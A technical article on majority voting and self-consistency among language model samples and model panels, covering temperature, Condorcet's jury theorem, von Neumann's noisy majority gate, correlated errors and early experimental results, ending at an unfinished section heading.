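# Majority voting and self-consistency among language model samples and agent ensembles

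## Repeated model answers and the idea of voting on them

Majority voting produces a single answer from one or more language models by asking the same question more than once and keeping the most common answer. When one model supplies all the answers and writes out its reasoning before each, the procedure is called self-consistency, a name a group of Google researchers gave it in 2022. It needs no further training or access to the model's internals, though the extra runs cost money. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts it among the most widely used ways of improving a model's answers at the time of use. Majority voting is also used with groups of agents (language models set to work on a task, each with its own instructions or tools) and with mixed sets of models from different makers.

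The idea of voting comes from engineering, where a designer with only unreliable parts builds several copies and takes the majority output. Whether it carries over to language models depends on how their mistakes are distributed across repeated answers, which in turn depends on why those answers differ.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A complete answer drawn this way is a sample. Two samples for the same prompt start from the same probabilities and diverge at the first draw that gives different tokens.

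Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draws vary. As Pozo Ramos (2026), in the glossary entry *temperature*, defines it, the software divides every score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG* glossary gives a worked example with three candidates for the next word. At a temperature of 1, "spaceman" has a probability of 66.5%, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares those probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "spaceman" to 86.7% and lowers "friend" to 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Temperature changes how often the model picks the less likely words, but not the order of the candidates.

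As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and at zero the software simply picks that token each time (greedy decoding). This should give the same text on every run, but it usually doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) asked an open-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After the company rewrote the routines to remove this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

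Users of the newest models often cannot set the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave it out in the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, that earlier model accepts only 1.0 or no value. Anyone who votes over samples from these models therefore gets the variety that the default setting produces. The voting set-ups described below with a stated temperature used values from 0.5 to 0.8, so their results may not fully carry over to these models.

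Most of the variety that matters for a vote arises in the reasoning. A model that writes several hundred tokens of working (a chain of thought) before answering makes a random choice at each token, and a few of those choices decide the answer, whereas a model that answers "B" straight away makes only one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking who is the current British head of state. If the reasoning happens to give the year as 2021, the answer will be Queen Elizabeth, and if it gives 2024, King Charles. By the final line, almost no randomness remains. To find such forks, Bigelow and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5, swapped in each likely alternative at each position, and sampled a batch of continuations from there. On one question, the odds favoured the correct actress, Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token and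 then shifted sharply to a wrong one, Mia Sara.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but later work supports the same picture. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled reasoning from the start of each sentence and found particular sentences that steer the reasoning after them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) merged the sampled chains for each question into one graph and found that they often share a long opening and branch late. This is a mild problem for voting, because a mistake in the shared opening carries into every branch.

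A vote takes no notice of the route. It sees only where each chain ends, and many chains can end in the same place. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) writes the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ as a sum over all the reasoning texts $y$ that lead to it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,A(y)=a} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and $A(y)$ is the final answer that $y$ contains. The answer with the largest total probability is the modal answer. There are too many possible texts to compute the sum directly, so one estimates it by sampling texts and counting how often each answer appears.

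### The self-consistency procedure

That is what Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed. One prompts the model to reason before answering and draws a number of samples, each from scratch, so that no sample has access to another. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. Next one cuts the final answer out of each sample and discards the reasoning; for arithmetic, their parser took the first number after the words "The answer is". Then one counts how often each answer occurs and returns the most common. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the extracting, counting and choosing into one line:

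$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\mathrm{Extract}(y_k) = a\big)$$

$N$ is the number of samples, $y_k$ is the $k$-th sample, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the extracted answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise.

One of the problems in the 2022 paper concerns a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The right answer is 25 miles. PaLM, a large Google model of the time, gave 40 under greedy decoding: it took the 20 from the 60 and forgot the second stop. Two of its sampled chains reached 25, by different routes. Suppose now that five samples end like this (the routes to 25 and to 40 are PaLM's, the other two slips are invented):

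| Sample | Calculation | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 − 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 | 35 |

The count is two for 25 and one each for 40, 45 and 35, so the procedure returns 25. This answer has a plurality, which means more votes than any other answer but fewer than half. Papers in this field nearly always call this a "majority vote", and "vote" here also means a plurality vote. On a yes-or-no question, a plurality is also a majority unless there is a tie, so an answer with less than half the probability loses in the long run. On a question with many possible answers, a correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can still win if no wrong answer appears as often, but one that appears in 45% can lose if a single wrong answer appears in 50%.

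Whether voting helps therefore depends on whether the wrong answers scatter. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that they do, or at least that correct chains of reasoning, however different, agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones. This assumption worked well on the benchmarks of 2022, where voting raised accuracy on nearly every test, but the bike trip shows why it may not always hold. Forgetting the second stop is an easy mistake, and PaLM made it when decoding greedily. If half of all samples make the same mistake, the wrong answer, 40, wins the vote, and drawing forty samples instead of five makes that outcome more certain.

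### Who the voters are

Repeated samples of one model are the easiest voters to set up and the most alike. They share a prompt and the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that it uses to compute its probabilities), and therefore the same training data. They differ only in their random draws. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement a "self-ensemble".

A developer can also build several agents on one model and give each a different prompt or role, such as solving the problem or checking the solution for errors. The agents still share the same weights and training data. Wang and colleagues tested two simple versions of this as a comparison. In one, they shuffled the order of the worked examples in the prompt 40 times, and in the other, they wrote three different sets of examples by hand. In both, they took one greedy answer per prompt and then voted. A new prompt can lead the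 model to a reasoning path it would rarely take by chance, but it can't supply a fact the weights lack unless someone includes that fact in the prompt.

The models in a panel have different weights but usually get the same prompt. Their training data partly overlaps. Of the models in the 2022 paper, for example, LaMDA was trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, and PaLM on filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media. An error that is common on the web could have reached both. Unlike repeated samples from one model, the members of a panel also differ in ability, so two weak models can outvote a strong one.

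### Unreliable parts and a reliable whole

The engineering idea being tested is that several copies of an unreliable part, combined by a vote, can be more reliable than any one copy. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each voter alone.

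The result depends on two conditions. First, each voter must be right often enough. With voters who are right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35.2%, so the vote is worse than one voter alone. Second, the voters' errors must not coincide. If all three voters fail on the same occasions, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as each voter. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic theorem about such votes for juries in the eighteenth century. John von Neumann, working on circuits in the 1950s, found that adding copies no longer helps once the components' error rate passes a threshold.

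The second condition is the difficult one for language models, and a benchmark score does not show whether it holds. Consider two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly. One has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so a majority vote over three samples raises its accuracy to 78.4%. The other is always right on 70 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the remaining 30, so its accuracy stays at 70% however many samples are taken. In both cases the samples are statistically independent once the question is fixed. But a relay that sticks occasionally will probably work on the next attempt, while a model that has learned something false has the same bad odds on that question every time. Real models fall between these two extremes, and measurement is needed to find out where.

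### Answers that can be compared

Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, but said it could be extended to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two texts agree. Multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, and numbers are nearly as easy once there is a rule that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer.

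When answers are free-form text, the usual solution is to have a language model count the votes. *PoTRE* (2026) could rely on exact string matching for expert exam questions and for grid puzzles with a definite solution, but for open-ended finance questions it needed a model to read all the candidate answers, up to 16 of them, and name the most common. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, which takes six samples at a temperature of 0.8, extracts the final answers with a model at 0.1, and counts them with another model call. This is convenient, but the counting model can itself make mistakes, and only one call does the counting. It also has to settle questions that may have no right answer, such as whether two pieces of financial advice that recommend the same purchase for opposite reasons count as one vote or two.

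Votes on commands and code can split because the same correct answer can be written in different ways. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl`, which list files in the same way but count as different answers under exact matching. When the paper tested such commands with five samples per request, 86% of cases produced no single majority command. Its other test environments were a simulated shop with 1.18 million products and a household game that allows thousands of valid actions at some steps. The more ways there are to be right, the more the correct votes are divided, even if every sample is correct. Whole programs can be compared by what they do instead of how they are written, but someone has to supply inputs to run them on.

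Voting is more complicated when agents take a sequence of actions, because once two runs have taken different first steps, they are in different situations and their second steps no longer answer the same question. One can vote before each step, or let every run finish and vote on the results. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting over ten runs raised agents' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with a Llama model, 2.0 with a Claude model and not at all with a Gemini model. For comparison, it cites gains of 5 to 17 points on single questions answered with written reasoning. Its explanation is that voting helps only when a model's runs take different paths and some of those paths are correct.

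## What the mathematics of voting predicts

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published his theorem in 1785, for a jury that chooses between two options. Suppose that $N$ jurors vote, with $N$ odd to avoid ties, that each is right with the same probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever more than half the jurors are, so its chance of being right is the sum of the binomial probabilities of those cases:

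$$P_N = \sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{N-j}$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_N$ rises with every pair of jurors added and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, $P_N$ falls towards 0, and if $p$ is exactly one half, $P_N$ stays at one half for a jury of any size. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three jurors, 92.2% with eleven, and 97.4% with twenty-one. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of twenty-one reaches 82.6%.

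Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, wrote out a short proof because they could not find one in the machine learning handbooks. They add two voters to an existing group of $2m+1$ and ask when the newcomers can change the outcome. This happens only if the existing votes are as close as an odd number allows. If the correct answer leads by one vote, two wrong votes overturn it, and if it trails by one, two right votes rescue it. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives

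$$P_{2m+3} - P_{2m+1} = \binom{2m+1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so the sign depends only on whether $p$ is above or below one half. The step shrinks as the group grows. At $p = 0.7$, the first extra pair adds 8.4 percentage points, the second 5.3 and the third 3.7. The formula is also useful below, where $p$ is above one half for some questions and below it for others.

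### Several possible answers

Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to $k$ answers, provided each voter picks the right one with probability above $1/k$ and spreads its errors evenly over the rest. If the errors are not evenly spread, the vote can pick a common wrong answer even when the model is well above chance, as noted earlier. Conversely, an answer that appears in only 20% of samples can win if the other 80% all differ from one another (*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, 2025).

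The outcome depends on the margin $D$, the probability $p$ of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. For a given $p$, the margin is smallest when all the wrong samples agree, which gives $D = 2p-1$, and it approaches $p$ when wrong answers rarely repeat. Condorcet's two-option jury is therefore the worst case for a voter of given accuracy. The margin is always positive when $p$ is above one half, and it can be positive at lower $p$ if the wrong samples are split among different answers.

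The margin also determines how many votes are needed. Take the correct answer and a single rival, and score each sample +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score should come out near $D$, and the rival can win or tie only if the average is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent numbers strays from its expected value, puts the probability of that at no more than

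$$e^{-ND^2/2}$$

With $A$ possible answers, the correct one has $A-1$ rivals, and adding up their chances gives an error probability of at most $(A-1)\,e^{-ND^2/2}$. *Odds Law* (2026) derives this bound for a correct answer that is more probable than every alternative. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves the same bound for the modal answer, whether or not it is correct, and notes that it applies to self-consistency.

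Lowering the two-answer bound to 1% takes about 58 votes at $D = 0.4$ and about 921 at $D = 0.1$, since halving the margin quadruples the votes needed. The number of possible answers matters much less, because the votes needed grow only with its logarithm. At $D = 0.4$, four options require 72 votes and a thousand options require 144. The bound overestimates the votes needed. With two answers and $p = 0.7$, which is a margin of 0.4, the exact binomial sum gives an error below 1% at 31 votes, and for a margin of 0.1 the true number is roughly 540. The 40 samples that Wang and colleagues drew are enough to settle questions with a wide margin but too few for close ones.

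If $D$ is negative, the same bound shows that the probability of the correct answer winning shrinks at the same exponential rate. *Best-of-$\infty$* (2025) adds that, for any probability below 1, there is a number of votes after which the modal answer never loses first place, with at least that probability.

### Von Neumann's noisy majority gate

Condorcet assumed that votes are counted correctly, but in a circuit the device that takes the majority is made of the same unreliable parts as everything else. Von Neumann (1952) studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. The basic part is a three-input gate that should output the majority value of its inputs but outputs the opposite value with probability $g$.

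Suppose the three inputs come from three copies of the same circuit, each wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$. The output is then wrong in two cases: the inputs have a wrong majority and the gate works, or the inputs have a right majority and the gate fails. Together these give the error rate after the vote:

$$e' = g + (1-2g)(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

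One can now triplicate the whole arrangement, vote again and repeat. The question is where the error rate ends up. It stops changing when $e' = e$, which always has the solution $e = 1/2$. Dividing that solution out leaves a quadratic equation whose smaller root is

$$e_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-6g}{1-2g}}\right) \approx g + 3g^2$$

The square root is positive only if $g$ is below 1/6. In that case, any starting error below one half moves towards $e_0$ as the rounds continue. With $g$ at 8% and copies that start out wrong 30% of the time, the first three rounds give error rates of 26.1%, 22.2% and 18.6%, and the error settles between 10% and 11%. When $g$ is at or above the 1/6 threshold, every round moves the error rate towards one half, however good the copies were at the start, so redundancy adds errors instead of repairing them. With $g$ at 20%, copies that start out wrong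 only 10% of the time give 21.7% after one round, 27.2% after two and 30.9% after three.

The figure of 1/6 applies only to this gate and this favourable arrangement. In *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, Sun (2025) extends the calculation to majority gates with more inputs and finds that they tolerate more noise, about 23% with five inputs and about 32% with eleven. Sun compares von Neumann's gate with a limit due to Evans and Schulman, who showed that no circuit of three-input gates of any kind can compute reliably if each gate fails more than about 21% of the time.

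Computing something is harder than cleaning up a signal. In a working circuit, many gates receive inputs that are not copies of one another, and von Neumann could only guarantee an error of at most $g + 3e$ for those gates. The full construction in his lectures therefore needs $g$ below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of gates for each further layer of the circuit, which he called impractical. Later work distinguishes the two limits, as *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) does with its "denoising threshold" and "computation threshold". *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives the exact limit for computation as $(3-\sqrt{7})/4$, or about 8.9%, for circuits in which each two-input gate feeds only one other gate.

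The figure of 1/6 came from a setting where the counter was the weak part. In most votes on language model answers, the voters are the weak part, because a few lines of ordinary code do the counting and practically never miscount. With $g = 0$, the recursion becomes $e' = 3e^2 - 2e^3$, the error goes to zero from any starting point below one half, and the only remaining requirement is Condorcet's condition on the voters. But $g$ is above zero again when a model reads the answers and reports the most common one, as in some of the pipelines described earlier. Since $e'$ can never be smaller than $g$, a model that gets 3% of its counts wrong leaves an error rate of at least 3% in the result, however many samples it counts.

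Von Neumann's assumption of independent inputs does carry over, and it is essential. Without it, his lectures guarantee only that the output error is at most $g$ plus the sum of the three input errors, so voting could produce a higher error than any single input has.

### Samples of one model, taken question by question

Lefort and colleagues call independence "usually quite problematic" for classifiers, and this is true of different models. But samples from one model are exactly independent on a single question, since each is a fresh draw. The theorem and the margin bound therefore apply to self-consistency without approximation, but separately for each question, with that question's own $p$ and $D$.

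As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, leaving aside questions with an exact tie for first place. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on this fact. It gives each question a difficulty score equal to the negative of the margin, and calls questions with positive scores difficult. This report calls them hard questions.

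The threshold also applies to each question separately, which strains the comparison with circuits. An engineer can tell whether redundancy will help by measuring how often a type of gate fails and comparing that rate with 1/6. A model's overall error rate is not enough to tell whether voting will help. On a yes-or-no test, a model that is right 60% of the time on every question can get arbitrarily close to 100% with enough votes. A second model is always right on 90% of the questions and right 30% of the time on the others, so its accuracy starts at 93%, and voting lowers it to 90%. Voting harms the second model, even though it is more accurate to begin with, because all of its errors are on questions below the threshold.

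### A mixture of easy and hard questions

In the second model's case accuracy falls from the start. Chen and colleagues showed that it can also rise for a while and then fall, and the formula for adding two votes explains how. Take a set of yes-or-no questions. On a share $\alpha$ of them, the easy ones, a sample is right with probability $p_1$, above one half. On the rest it is right with probability $p_2$, below one half. Going from $2m+1$ votes to $2m+3$ changes the accuracy on the whole set by

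$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\Big(\alpha\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^{m+1}(2p_1-1)\; -\; (1-\alpha)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^{m+1}(1-2p_2)\Big)$$

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as votes are added, at rates that depend on $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_2(1-p_2)$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ and falls as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the term shrinks more slowly for whichever kind of question has a probability closer to one half.

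Suppose that 60% of the questions are easy with $p_1 = 0.85$ and 40% are hard with $p_2 = 0.40$:

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Accuracy on the easy questions is close to its limit after five votes, so more votes add little. Accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling for much longer, because at 40% the correct answer is only narrowly behind the wrong one and still sometimes wins by chance. With twenty-one votes, overall accuracy is back to where it was with one.

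With a single sample, the model fails on some easy questions by bad luck and succeeds on some hard ones by good luck. Voting removes both kinds of luck as the number of votes grows. In the limit, it gains $\alpha(1-p_1)$, or 9 points here, on the easy questions and loses $(1-\alpha)p_2$, or 16 points, on the hard ones, so accuracy ends 7 points below that of a single sample. Accuracy still rises from one vote to three to five, so someone who tested only those numbers might well conclude that fifty votes would be better still.

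For the general conditions, compare the two terms at the first step, from one vote to three. The gain is larger than the loss if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > \frac{p_2(1-p_2)(1-2p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)(2p_1-1)}$$

For $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.40$, this requires more than 35% of the questions to be easy. The effect of further votes depends on whether the gain on easy questions or the loss on hard ones shrinks faster. If $p_1 + p_2$ is greater than 1, $p_2$ is closer to 0.5 than $p_1$ is, so the gain shrinks faster. Accuracy then rises and later falls if the inequality holds, and falls from the start if it does not. If $p_1 + p_2$ is less than 1, the loss shrinks faster, so accuracy rises throughout if the inequality holds, and otherwise falls and then rises. For example, with 40% of questions at 0.65 and the rest at 0.10, accuracy is 0.320 with one vote, 0.304 with three and 0.322 with seven, and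 it approaches 0.40 as more votes are added. If the sum is exactly 1, the gain and loss shrink at the same rate, so accuracy never changes direction.

These conditions differ from those printed in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which has accuracy rising throughout in the case where it rises and then falls. One inequality in the proof is the wrong way round: when $p_1 + p_2$ exceeds 1, the ratio of $p_1(1-p_1)$ to $p_2(1-p_2)$ is below 1 and not above it. The paper's own simulations agree with the corrected version, and so does its formula for the best number of votes,

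$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

which comes from setting the gain equal to the loss. For the example in the table it gives 5.2, and the nearest odd number is 5. The formula applies where accuracy rises and then falls, and it requires knowing $\alpha$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Real question sets contain many levels of difficulty and more than two answers, and for those Chen and colleagues fit an approximate curve to each question from a limited number of samples.

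### What a panel of different models is worth

A panel uses different models, which may be right where the first model is wrong. The vote is also harder to analyze, because the voters are no longer equally good and their errors no longer come from one distribution.

When voters differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even if all errors are independent. If a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. A plain majority doesn't beat the 90% model until six of the 70% models vote with it, which raises accuracy to 91.1%. Shteingart and colleagues show that for equally able voters and two equally likely answers, no other way of using the votes beats a plain majority, because each vote shifts the log-odds by the same amount, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When abilities differ, each vote should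 be weighted by this amount, using that voter's own accuracy $p$. The 90% model's weight is 2.20, which is more than the two 70% models' combined weight of 1.70 (0.85 each), so the best rule for the panel of three is to ignore the two weaker models.

Correlated errors limit the panel in a different way. Suppose for simplicity that $k$ models have the same error rate and that every pair has the same error correlation $r$. Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, with a one for each question that a model gets wrong. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single model's entries, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

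$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

This is a classical result from the theory of investment portfolios, and Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies it to language models. With independent voters the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$. Asking how many independent voters would give the same variance as the correlated panel leads to the effective number of votes:

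$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ and never passes it.

| Error correlation $r$ | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models steady the count about as much as two independent ones would.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, go from the variance of the count to the error of the final answer. In their model each question has a shared component $U$, the same for every member of the panel, and each member $j$ adds some noise $\xi_j$ of its own. Both are standard normal variables. The member answers wrongly if

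$$\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j$$

falls below a cut-off chosen to give it its actual error rate $\varepsilon$. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula. The parameter $\rho$ is a correlation between the hidden scores, and it is usually higher than the correlation $r$ between the errors themselves. For an unlimited number of models with the same $\varepsilon$ below one half, the error that remains is

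$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues fitted for twelve models on medical questions, an infinite panel would still be wrong 12.8% of the time. At $\rho = 0.1$ the floor is 0.4%, and at 0.9 it is 18.8%. No cleverer way of combining the answers gets below it, because Turkmen and colleagues derive it for the best possible rule.

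The floor has the same source as the limit for repeated samples. Once $U$ is fixed, the models' errors are independent, and a large panel is wrong whenever $U$ is so low that each member is more likely wrong than right. The formula gives the probability of drawing such a question. A panel can reduce the share of such questions if its members find different questions difficult.

### Failing together

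The common-shock model describes the dependence between voters more crudely. With probability $q$ a question defeats every voter at once. Otherwise each voter errs independently with probability $a$. The all-wrong rate of a panel of $k$ models is then

$$q + (1-q)\,a^k$$

As the panel grows, the second part quickly approaches zero, while the first stays the same. On the questions where everyone fails, there is no correct answer to choose, so voting can be right on at most $1-q$ of the questions. Josef Chen states more generally that any procedure that returns one of the members' own answers has an accuracy of at most 1 minus the all-wrong rate. The same limit applies to a router, which picks one model for each question. It doesn't apply to procedures that write a new answer after reading the members' answers.

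If $q$ is 10% and $a$ is 20%, each voter alone is right 72% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, three voters reach 80.6%, five reach 84.8%, and a very large panel approaches 90%. Correlation limits the gain from voting, but the gain can still be substantial. These figures are a counterexample to a corollary in the paper by Lefort and colleagues, according to which a majority should do no better than its best member once independence fails.

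Most studies of panels report the average correlation between pairs of models, since pairs are easy to compare. Unfortunately, for three or more voters the pairwise figures do not determine the all-wrong rate. Chen's proof uses two panels of three, which one can lay out as four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three right | All three wrong |
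| 2 | Only A right | Only A wrong |
| 3 | Only B right | Only B wrong |
| 4 | Only C right | Only C wrong |

In both panels, every model is wrong half the time and any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the models in the first panel are never all wrong on the same question, while those in the second are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. The first panel still has the less accurate majority vote, which is right 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the second.

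Individual error rates and the rates at which pairs of voters err together do not fully determine the probability of each combination of right and wrong votes. Three voters have eight possible combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so seven numbers are needed to specify them all. The three individual rates and three pairwise rates provide six, leaving one undetermined. With ten voters, 1,023 numbers are needed, and the individual and pairwise rates provide 55.

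The same thing can happen with more realistic panels. Suppose a panel's members behave like the samples in the earlier mixture, each right 85% of the time on the easy 60% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, and independent once the question is fixed. Each member is right 67% of the time overall, and the error correlation between any two is 0.22. A common-shock panel with $q = 0.098$ and $a = 0.257$ has the same accuracy per member and the same correlation, so the effective number of votes has the same limit of 4.5 in both panels. But as the panels grow, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% in the common-shock panel and 60% in the mixture, which is lower than the accuracy of any single member. The effective number of votes therefore measures how much a panel reduces random variation in the vote count, but gives very little information about whether the majority settles on the right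 answer.

A low all-wrong rate does not guarantee an accurate vote either. With ten members, the mixture panel has at least one correct member on 99.8% of the questions, but its majority's accuracy still approaches 60% as the panel grows. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one member gets right, is an upper limit on the vote's accuracy. The vote gets near that limit only if the members who are right outnumber those who agree on the same wrong answer.

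Pairwise correlation also becomes a worse guide to joint failure as the panel grows. The Gaussian model of Turkmen and colleagues, fitted to a common-shock panel's error rates and pairwise correlation, gives the correct all-wrong rate for two voters by construction. As voters are added, its predicted rate falls towards zero, because in the model each voter has some chance of being right on even a very difficult question. The true rate levels off at $q$. Someone who relied on the fitted model would therefore overestimate the possible gain most for the largest panels, which are also the most expensive to run.

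Chen's alternative is to count, on a test with known answers, the questions that every member gets wrong, and to put a confidence limit on the rate. But such questions may be rare. If they make up 1% of all questions, a test of 200 will contain about two on average, and it has roughly a one in seven chance of containing none.

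## Experiments with repeated samples from one model

For repeated samples from one model, the mathematics does not determine how often the modal answer is correct or how far it leads the next most common answer, so both have to be measured. Most experiments report only the accuracy of a single answer and the accuracy after a vote, and readers have to infer these two quantities from the difference.

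### The 2022 results

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), two versions of GPT-3 (175 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). The tests covered six sets of arithmetic word problems, several sets of commonsense questions, and two artificial tasks, including joining the last letters of four words. They averaged each result over ten runs of 40 samples each and compared it with a single greedy answer. The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The table gives some of PaLM's other results. Its last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the share of the original errors that voting eliminated.

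| Test | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 | 36% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 94.7% | 99.3% | 4.6 | 87% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 | 26% |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 | 24% |
| CommonsenseQA (commonsense) | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 | 8% |

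PaLM started at 79.0% on both SVAMP, an arithmetic test, and CommonsenseQA, but majority voting raised its SVAMP score by more than four times as much as its CommonsenseQA score. A likely reason is that wrong answers vary more in arithmetic than in multiple-choice questions with only a few options.

Voting also did little for models that were almost never right. UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K and stayed at 0.0% on the last-letter task, where there were no correct answers to count.

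Wang and colleagues plotted LaMDA's accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. It kept rising, but more and more slowly. They advised users to start with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the gain. Part of the gain from the first few votes only recovers accuracy lost by sampling at random. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but 19.7% with one random sample. Voting over five samples raised the score to 24.9%, over ten to 25.3% and over forty to 26.9%. The forty-sample score is therefore 7.2 points above that of one random sample, but only 3.3 points above that of greedy decoding.

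Other comparisons in the paper suggest that the variety has to come from the reasoning. When LaMDA gave one greedy answer to each of 40 reorderings of the prompt, voting raised its GSM8K score only from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 random samples raised it to 27.7%. With prompts that led the model to write bare equations instead of sentences, voting added 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the shortness of the equations, which gave the samples little chance to diverge.

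### More samples or a larger model

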